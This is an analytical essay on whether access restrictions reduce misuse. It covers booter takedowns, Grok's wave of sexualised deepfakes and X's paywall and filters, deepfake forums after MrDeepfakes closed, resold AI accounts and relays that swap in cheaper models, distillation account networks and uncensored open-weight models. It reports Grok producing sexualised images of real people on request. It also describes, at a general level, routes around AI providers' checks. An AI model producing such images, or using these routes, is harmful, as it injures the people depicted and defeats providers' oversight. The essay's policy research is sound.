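In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters, which are sites that sell DDoS attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary fall in attack traffic. One booter had a spare address ready, and within three days the new site was among the million most popular in the world, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). Arrests had an even shorter effect. They reduced attacks for about two weeks, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019).

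A much larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when police took down 48 of the largest booters, about half of those in operation. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effect with four datasets. Two came from decoy servers that record attacks, one from the security company Netscout, and one from the totals that booters publish to attract customers. The last column of the table converts the study's regression results, which allow for season and trend, into percentages.

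| Data | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Simple fall | Fall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout (attacks typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The fall lasted six weeks at most. These figures may overstate the fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

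Visits to booter websites fell far more than attacks did. Of the 48 booters in the first operation, 25 came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. One explanation is that casual customers left and a small group of heavy users carried on, in which case the takedown cut the number of misusers much more than the harm. After the second operation, visits to the sites that had returned fell by 70 percent but recovered in two weeks, which Vu and colleagues interpret as a sign of a smaller and more committed group of users.

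The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Police had just seized many of those addresses again, so some of the returning visitors may only have seen a police notice. Customers may also have switched to new booters instead of stopping. The two biggest booters survived both operations but grew no faster than before, and the recovery in attacks came from small new sites.

Many customers seem to have been unskilled. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy that hid the visitor's address, and three-quarters of the internet addresses visited just one of the seized sites. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals "would be a win". This could keep teenagers out of crime and leave police with fewer people to pursue. But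 it would help victims only if attacks also stayed down, and they did not after the 2022 operation.

Warning adverts, a gentler measure, worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts to warn people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. A warning is easy to ignore, so the adverts probably worked mainly on people who were still undecided or didn't know the attacks were illegal. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results, and in Britain the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

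## Sexual deepfakes before and after access was restricted

In the winter of 2025–26, the social network X made it almost effortless to turn a stranger's photo into a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), then made it harder again about two weeks later. This is the closest thing to an experiment in which an AI service removes friction and then puts some of it back. Misuse rose enormously and then fell, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the restored friction, because X also tightened its content filters within days.

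### One reply instead of four steps

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. When someone mentions Grok's account in a post on X, Grok replies publicly in the same thread. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that users could edit images with Grok, including photos that other people had posted, according to the timeline in Dupré (2026), *Live Coverage*.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and posting a sexual deepfake of a real person used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it. On X, a one-line reply to Grok replaced these steps, because the photo was already there and Grok published the result under it.

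Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December and over 4.4 million in the next nine, according to a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

The Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41 percent, were sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65 percent, or about three million, were sexualised. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included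 men and children. It also counted anyone in swimwear, so some of the images may show people who requested them.

Easy access can't fully explain the surge, because free editing was also available for most of the nine quieter days. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. But the publicity would probably have had much less effect if everyone who saw the picture had needed to find a specialised app and upload a photo to it.

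Much of this misuse also appears to have been new, rather than moved from other sites. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok. Five other leading deepfake websites averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over the same period, according to Nolan (2026), *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Even if those sites had lost most of their users to Grok, they could have supplied only a small part of its output. (The comparison leaves out images that people made in private apps and never posted.)

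A rate limit was in place throughout, since X had introduced the feature for free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A daily cap does little when very many people each make a few images. In *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, a sample of 20,000 Grok images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. The sample was incomplete, so the true average was higher, but the images clearly didn't come from a handful of heavy users whom a cap could have stopped.

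### The paywall and the ban

On 8 January, or 9 January in some reports, free users who asked Grok for an image in a public reply began to get a message that they needed a paid subscription. Subscriptions that included the feature cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. People who already subscribed paid nothing extra.

The paywall also had large gaps. According to TechSpot (2026), it stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in X's mobile app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed. A free user who knew this could carry on with a few extra taps instead of paying $8. They had to make the image in private and then post it themselves, so the paywall mainly made publishing a separate step again.

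On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This was a content safeguard rather than friction, and it applied to subscribers too. X also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal.

The ban did not cover Grok's own app and website. In an update on 20 January, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that people could use them to make images far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform.

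### How far the images fell

On 9 January, immediately after access was restricted, a public feed of Grok's images contained far fewer undressing pictures than before, according to WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*. Bouchaud told the magazine that the requests and results were of the same kind, "just fewer than before". Conger and colleagues also report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images.

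The best available figure for the size of the drop comes second-hand from The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a short news summary. It reports that Oh counted roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour after the paywall, 78 percent fewer than the 6,700 an hour of a few days earlier. Oh's counts seem to have missed many images, since the Times figures work out to an average of about 20,000 images of all kinds an hour, but the comparison is still informative if Oh used the same method both times.

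Oh's percentages also allow a rough estimate of how many other images Grok produced. Harmful images made up 85 percent of its output before the paywall and about 60 percent after it, which leaves about 1,200 other images an hour before and 1,000 after, a fall of only 15 percent. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, and if the later share was really 65 percent, the other images fell by about a third. Either way, sexualised images fell much more than the rest, even though the paywall applied to both.

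The share of sexualised images kept falling. Bouchaud found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53 percent of the images from 25 December to 1 January. AI Forensics found that this share was below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January.

Fontana and colleagues provide the most careful measurement, but it covers only the period after both restrictions. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request. A human reviewer checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. The figure falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

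| Source of the count | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| Oh | After the paywall | Harmful images | About 60% |
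| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Images with people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | 2.94–3.05% |

The 53 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, so they do not show that abuse fell by that much. A holiday photo of someone already wearing a bikini counts as minimal attire, but Fontana and colleagues count it only if a user asked Grok to sexualise it. They also count edits that leave people fully dressed, such as putting them in a suggestive pose. Only the two AI Forensics figures are directly comparable, and they cover less than three weeks.

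### Paywall, filters, novelty or the app

The paywall probably caused much of the sudden drop in the number of images. A craze usually fades over days or weeks, but reporters saw a difference on the day the paywall appeared. The paywall also blocked most users from the easiest way to make the images, so some drop was almost certain.

The fall in the sexualised share is harder to attribute to the paywall. Suppose Grok makes 1,000 images an hour, 530 of them showing people in minimal attire, and a paywall stops 80 percent of requests of each kind. Of the 200 images left, 106 show minimal attire, so the share is still 53 percent. The share falls only if something reduces sexualised images by a larger proportion than other images. To get from 53 percent to 10 percent, the number of minimal-attire images has to fall by about 90 percent even if the number of other images doesn't change.

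One possible reason is that misusers were less willing to pay than other users. Someone who joins in a cruel joke because it is free may well not pay $8 to repeat it, while someone who uses Grok's images for work may pay or already have a subscription. If so, the paywall reduced misuse more than legitimate use, which is the condition for a uniform restriction under Anderljung and Hazell's ratios. Oh's figures are consistent with this explanation, but also with X having begun to tighten its filters by then.

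Filters are more likely than the paywall to have caused the later fall. A paywall has most of its effect on the first day, but Oh found a harmful share of about 60 percent after it went up. Four or five days later, AI Forensics' figure was under 10 percent. The two used different definitions, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. AI Forensics took its result as a sign that X had installed safeguards. X announced the ban on 14 January but may have been testing or introducing the new filters before then.

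Later requests also show signs of a filter. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Around the end of December, "bikini" was among the most prominent words in Bouchaud's sample of requests. In the later data from Fontana and colleagues, only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, while 54 percent involved another or broader change into a sexualised outfit. Some users may have switched to wording that worked, which would be displacement to another method. But Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so users may have kept asking for bikinis and been refused.

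Fading novelty must have caused some of the decline. The surge began with a joke by one of the most followed people on X, and by mid-January the joke was two weeks old and governments were investigating. There is no good way to estimate how the craze would have declined without restrictions, because there is no similar platform where it ran its course unrestricted. Even a perfect count of Grok's images on X could not separate the effect of boredom from the effect of the filters after the first few days.

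Some misuse may also have moved out of view. Counts of the images that Grok posted would miss any that free users made in the Grok app and posted from their own accounts. The measured fall may therefore overstate the fall in abuse. Nobody has published figures on how many sexual deepfakes people made in the app before and after the paywall, so the amount of abuse that moved there is unknown.

The effect on harm is uncertain for the same reason. An image that Grok posted under a woman's own photo reached her and her followers immediately, and a stranger could do this repeatedly. A private image does less damage if nobody else sees it. But the app made more explicit images than Grok did on X, and people can share those too. If most former users of the public feature gave up or kept their images private, harm fell substantially. If a small number sent nude images from the app to a victim's classmates,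 harm could have fallen much less than the number of public images did.

### Who carried on, and who profited

The users Fontana and colleagues identified were presumably subscribers, since X had by then limited Grok's public image generation to paying accounts. Of the 19,998 people in the sample who asked for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed sexualised image of a real person.

| Users | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
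|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 669 | 44% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56% |
| The nine most active (included above) | 9 | 309 | 20% |

This is consistent with the paywall having removed casual users and left a persistent core. However, a small group often produces most of the abuse on a service even without restrictions, and there is no similar breakdown for early January. The sample also missed many conversations, so some of the 669 users with one case were probably repeat users.

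The concentration of cases among repeat users suggests that the paywall would be better used to back up account bans. If X had closed the accounts of all 170 repeat users on their second case, it would have prevented 517 of the 1,526 cases in the sample, unless the users came back, which would have required each of them to pay for another subscription.

Critics objected to the paywall on moral and practical grounds. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said it had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called it "the monetisation of abuse" because X could now earn money from people who made these images. She accepted that it "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but pointed out that few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

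If Oh's counts are roughly right, "marginally" understates the fall in public images, but the objection does not depend on the volume. A company that charges for access has a financial reason to keep its remaining customers, who include the most persistent abusers. The victims of those abusers gain nothing when casual users stop. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and was a frequent target, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which on X means they paid, so the paywall changed very little for her.

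The value of a payment record is also disputed. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* treats the paywall as a chance to track offenders. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to use, and that a payment record identifies someone only after the image exists. A payment record could deter people who expect the police to use it, but the low conviction rates Pickering mentioned suggest that few people would expect that.

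### After MrDeepfakes closed

Websites whose members sought out sexual deepfakes are a very different case. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, shut down because a service provider had withdrawn.

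Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two large pornography forums they call Website A and Website B. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, people who posted after at least two months without posting.

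The researchers used a synthetic control to estimate how activity would have developed without the new law and the closure. The study of age-verification laws used the same method to compare US states, but here the comparison was between sections of the same site. For the deepfake section of Website A, for example, the researchers found a weighted mix of other pornography sections whose activity had followed the same course before 28 April. They assumed that the law and the closure would affect the deepfake section but not the others, so they could use the mix's later activity as the estimate.

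To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the affected one. The table's last column shows the deepfake section's rank in this test. A rank of first means that the section departed from its forecast more than any other section did, relative to how well the forecast had fitted before.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
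|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

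Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity on all three sites stayed at or above the counterfactual forecast, and that the pressure mainly moved activity from one platform to another. Posts in the celebrity section of Website B did fall below the forecast, but not by a statistically significant amount, and some users may have stopped tagging their posts as celebrities or fakes. There is no sign that the new federal crime and the loss of a major site reduced activity on the remaining sites.

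The 4chan result matters most for ordinary victims. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. But the result is also among the least certain. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident and did not return to its earlier level until about 19 May, so it was still recovering when the two events occurred. Also, with only ten sections to compare, a section has a one in ten chance of ranking first by coincidence.

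On Website A, posts began to rise faster than the forecast in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks by 16 March. Moving the starting date to 16 March left the gap about the same, at 763 posts a week. This shows that the rise was real but not what caused it. The law and the closure came only a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects either.

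A bigger problem for the displacement theory is that MrDeepfakes seems too small to account for the increase. According to an earlier study that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, it had 48,734 posts with media from 1,880 contributors, or about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week, and over the 23 weeks after the vote it gained about 2,500 more newly active contributors than expected. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and some of its many viewers may have started to post elsewhere, but much of the growth probably had another source.

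Better AI tools could explain the growth. If image generators became easier to use during 2025, deepfake sections would have grown faster than ordinary pornography sections with or without the law. Compared with a synthetic control built from ordinary sections, that growth would look like an effect of the intervention. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the pressure failed to stop the growth than that it moved abuse from one site to another.

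### Casual users and dedicated communities

The two cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that friction stops opportunists but not determined people, because part of the contrast between them comes from where the researchers looked. The steep fall after the Grok restrictions was measured in the place that X restricted. The MrDeepfakes study, which found growth after pressure on deepfake communities, covers places that stayed open. Measuring only MrDeepfakes would have shown a fall of 100 percent, and counting deepfakes in the Grok app might have shown a rise in January.

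The interventions also differed. X restricted a tool, and later what it would produce. The closure of MrDeepfakes removed a meeting place but left its members with the same software, skills and files. The new law threatened punishment but did not make images harder to create, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were removing images. The law resembles the early German helmet rule, which had no effect on motorcycle theft until police began to issue fines.

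Even so, the type of user probably explains part of the difference. Most people who used Grok in early January were on X for other reasons, saw strangers making these images and needed only a few words to join in. In the threshold model, many of them had small margins, so losing the ability to request an image in a one-line reply could be enough to stop them. Members of a deepfake forum had already searched for the forum, and some had registered to see hidden sections. They had also learned where to find tools and people who would fulfil their requests. When one forum closed, another offered nearly the same thing for free.

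In an earlier case, many members of Reddit's deepfake forum moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the services and communities behind sexual deepfakes. The study also reports that Telegram groups have formed around making such images with Grok, so Grok's users included organised groups as well as people following a craze. In *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang found links on 4chan to Grok and Meta AI, as well as to specialised undressing sites, downloadable models and private groups. Someone who learned about Grok there already had links to substitutes when X restricted it.

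## The trade in AI accounts and the use of open-weight models

Someone who can't get an account with an AI company, or doesn't want one in their own name, can buy access from a reseller or use an open-weight model. People other than determined criminals use both options. Most of the resellers' customers seem to be programmers and students who want a good model at a low price, so the size of the market is a poor measure of how much misuse gets past the companies' checks.

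### Who sells access and who buys it

The largest resale market appears to be Chinese. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported countries. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an open trade on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram. Resellers pass customers' requests to Anthropic through accounts the resellers control, so customers don't need an Anthropic account and can pay in yuan. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, and researchers call them relays or shadow APIs.

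Few sellers run the whole business. Some supply accounts, others run the servers, and others resell access to individuals. If Anthropic closes one reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. Her research rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out, and nobody has independently verified some of her claims.

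The customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Qian, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, found in 2025 that the most popular Taobao seller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales. Judging by the reviews, many buyers were IT or computer science students, and some wrote that Claude had helped them pass their classes or get into a PhD programme. Many sellers had previously topped up accounts for computer games.

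Academics also buy resold access for their research, through services known as shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 projects from two leading 2024 conferences whose published code used a model through an API, and found that 21 of them used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear information about themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

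Some programmers make the free allowance in a company's own app available to other software. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this with 64 AI services. Ninety-three percent of the projects dated from 2026, although that share may exaggerate the growth if older projects have since disappeared. These figures count projects rather than users, and ten projects received 89 percent of the stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

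The known English-language services are small. In 2026 Okta, which sells login and sign-up security, found more than half a dozen sellers on underground forums and messaging apps, which it considers a fraction of the total. One had accidentally revealed that it had 881 customers, and another had fewer than 1,000. Okta has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fraudulent sign-ups, but figures this low are unlikely to exaggerate the problem. If these services are typical, most people who can open an ordinary account do so, and the main demand comes from people the AI companies exclude.

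Some buyers want anonymity. Many of the sellers Okta describes ask for no personal details and accept cryptocurrency. Nobody has estimated how many buyers want anonymity because they plan a crime.

### Access below the official price

Resold access usually costs much less than the official product, even though the seller has to deal with the checks and wants a profit.

| Product | Date | Resale price | Official price |
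|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro account with a VPN, per month | 2025 | $27 | $20 |
| Claude Pro through a reseller's own site, per month | 2025 | $9 | $20 |
| API use through Chinese resellers | 2025 and 2026 | 10–30 cents | $1 |
| API use through one English-language reseller | July 2026 | 5–15 cents | $1 |

Only the first row shows something like a price for getting past friction. The buyer received an official account, and the extra $7 a month covered the VPN, the seller's effort and a profit. This was a year before Anthropic began checking some users' identities.

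The other prices are low because resellers use promotional credits, split one flat-rate subscription among several customers or sometimes pay with stolen cards. Some resellers may also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data, though Qian could not establish how common this is. A customer who accepts these risks pays less by avoiding the check than by passing it.

Resale prices did not visibly change after Anthropic tightened its ownership rule and introduced identity checks. Qian gave the same range, 70 to 90 percent below the official price, before the changes in 2025 and after them in May 2026. The comparison is rough, because the identity checks were only weeks old in May and applied to few users. Qian could still use Claude in mainland China without facing one. Resellers might also have kept prices steady by secretly supplying a worse model.

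Prices can't reveal how much misuse there is either, because a reseller can charge a student and a fraudster the same.

### Paying for one model and getting another

Customers can't see which model a reseller uses to answer them. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three popular shadow APIs by comparing their answers with the characteristic answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service but about 37 percent through the resellers. The tests support the conclusion that some resellers substituted cheaper models, but they can't prove which model produced an answer.

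*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer and larger group of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked questions that the official models answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. Of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, seven gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

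A relay that differs from the official service may still be using the same model, because altered settings or hidden instructions could also cause the difference. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model changed from passing to failing or the reverse.

Some of the discounts were also smaller than they looked. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could check the bill at only one of the five, which charged for the extra tokens.

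Neither study used a random sample. Wu and colleagues left out relays without an English interface and those that took only cryptocurrency, so they probably missed the services that most Chinese customers and many criminals use.

Resellers that substitute weaker models may hold back bargain hunters more than determined buyers. A person who wants insulting messages from the cheapest reseller may get a weak model and never notice. A hacker who needs the best model will probably notice on difficult tasks, and can compare several relays or pay full price elsewhere. This difference would fit the hypothesis, but neither study looked at misuse.

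A buyer may also get a model that is more likely to help with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that some resold models scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official version, while others scored slightly lower.

Some buyers get nothing. Okta contacted a vendor who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership when the trial ended. A major crime forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers.

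### Determined misusers in the companies' reports

The companies' threat reports provide better evidence about determined misuse than the resale market does. OpenAI had counted more than 40 disrupted networks by 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators included suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals after money, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One operation used a network of fake dating apps to defraud users, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

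According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have also used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

All of these people got access to Claude despite its phone checks and other conditions, so friction doesn't stop every determined misuser. But these cases can't show what share it stops, because someone who gave up at sign-up would never appear in a threat report.

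The cases are unrepresentative in two other ways. Companies can report only the misuse they catch, and careful operators are harder to catch, so the reports probably miss a good deal of determined misuse. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so its cases include almost no casual misuse. Influence operations fill 40 pages of the report and scams only four, but these page counts don't show how common each is.

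Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos-class models. Tighter access to those models could be the reason, but they may also have been too new or too expensive for most misusers, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

Conversations among criminals suggest that they worry about exposure. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied 163 conversations on 21 cybercrime forums from January to July 2025. Participants were curious about both ordinary AI tools and tools made for crime, but they had doubts about how well AI worked and how it would affect their own security. Someone worried about security might well avoid a service that requires a passport. However, the conversations predate the much more capable models of 2026, and offenders who already use AI successfully may have little reason to discuss it.

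### The account networks that copied Claude

The largest known account networks had a commercial purpose. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, which can be a cheap way to copy some of that model's abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

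In a later and much bigger case, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Those figures show why rate limits do little against a large network. On the busiest day, the average account made at most about 860 exchanges, or fewer than one a minute. A cap low enough to slow this network would also have stopped many ordinary developers.

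One-time checks have a similar weakness. Suppose each account had cost $30, the invented price of a verified account in the earlier example. The 3,500 accounts would have cost $105,000, less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges. Even if the network had needed ten times as many accounts over the three months, it would still have paid under a cent per exchange, which a large technology company could easily afford.

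These numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest. Some critics accused it of trying to protect its lead by encouraging tighter rules for Chinese competitors. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to think that a few AI companies built the account networks for copying. In her view, the networks serve a much wider public, and the copying may partly rely on records of what ordinary customers asked. The number of fraudulent accounts therefore doesn't show how many people have harmful aims.

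### Models that need no account

People who run an open-weight model face none of the developer's rate limits or identity checks, and many versions also lack content safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for these "uncensored" versions. They started with 1,218 known examples and traced other models derived from them or trained on similar data.

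The search identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored, which suggests that at least 96 percent of the list is correct.

Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but most of those downloads were probably harmless. The most popular was Mistral-7B, with over 19 million. It is a general-purpose model that came without moderation, and many developers use it as a starting point for their own models.

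There is much less direct evidence of criminal use. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub projects that ran on uncensored models, along with 32 related listings on three underground forums. The uses included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and help with hacking and malicious code. There could be far more criminals than listings, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer.

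Running a model takes some skill, which creates friction of its own. One uncensored chat service had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month, although free models were available. They may have paid for convenience or extra features, but many probably could not or would not set up a model themselves. On the forums, experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts, so this obstacle may shrink. The largest models also need far more computing power than a home computer has, and renting that power usually requires an account and payment.

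People who switch to an open-weight model no longer have to accept a much weaker one. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

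An identity check on a leading model can therefore keep an ability from a capable misuser for only a limited time. If these gaps persist, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in an open-weight model by July or August. That delay could still be valuable if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws the skill would expose. The gaps are averages over many tests, however, so a particular dangerous ability could spread sooner or later.

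The delay only matters for misuse that needs the newest models. An open-weight model from a year or two ago is good enough for fake reviews or simple scam messages, so a check on today's best model will stop only people who don't look for another model. This is another reason to put the heaviest friction on the most advanced abilities.

Russia offers a rough example of users switching models. From 1 October 2026, Russian users reported a wave of blocked Claude accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) reports that the share of requests going to Chinese models on the Russian AI platform Kodik rose from 15.4 percent in May to 38 percent in November. That period began five months before the reported blocks, and some Chinese models are also cheaper, so the blocks can explain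 at most part of the rise. The figures come from one platform and don't distinguish misuse from ordinary work.

### Whether friction helps when people get round it

Qian concludes that blocking access rarely stops determined users and instead creates profitable markets for people who help them get in. Defenders of friction can reply that it was never meant to stop everyone. It may still be worthwhile if it raises misusers' costs, slows them down and leaves evidence.

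The argument about costs is weak if it means money, because resold access is cheaper than the official product and the account networks could spread the price of an account over thousands of requests. But buying from a reseller is also risky, since the reseller can read every prompt and may sell it or use it for blackmail. Someone planning a serious crime has to trust a stranger with the details, which may deter them more than a $30 price. Okta similarly warns that the anonymity of these services "cuts both ways".

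There is some evidence that enforcement disrupts the trade. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic works to detect and break up the networks that provide access in China, and Okta warns that sudden account closures can interrupt customers' work. If Qian is right that new services can start within hours, sellers face a short delay. Customers who have to find another seller may wait longer, but nobody has measured how long misusers stay without access or how many give up.

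Stronger sign-up requirements might cause more trouble for sellers who need a constant supply of new accounts. Okta recommends requiring every new user to have a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. It concedes that a determined person could still open an account, but expects the requirement to make mass sign-ups by bots unprofitable. Okta sells this technology, and its forecast is untested. OpenAI is acting against resellers directly. From 20 November 2026, it requires approval for outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

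The strongest argument for friction is that it produces evidence. Account details and payment records can help a company connect separate acts of misuse and identify who was responsible. Anthropic reports that it used what it learned from each disrupted operation to improve its safeguards, and that it shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Developers don't get comparable information about people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

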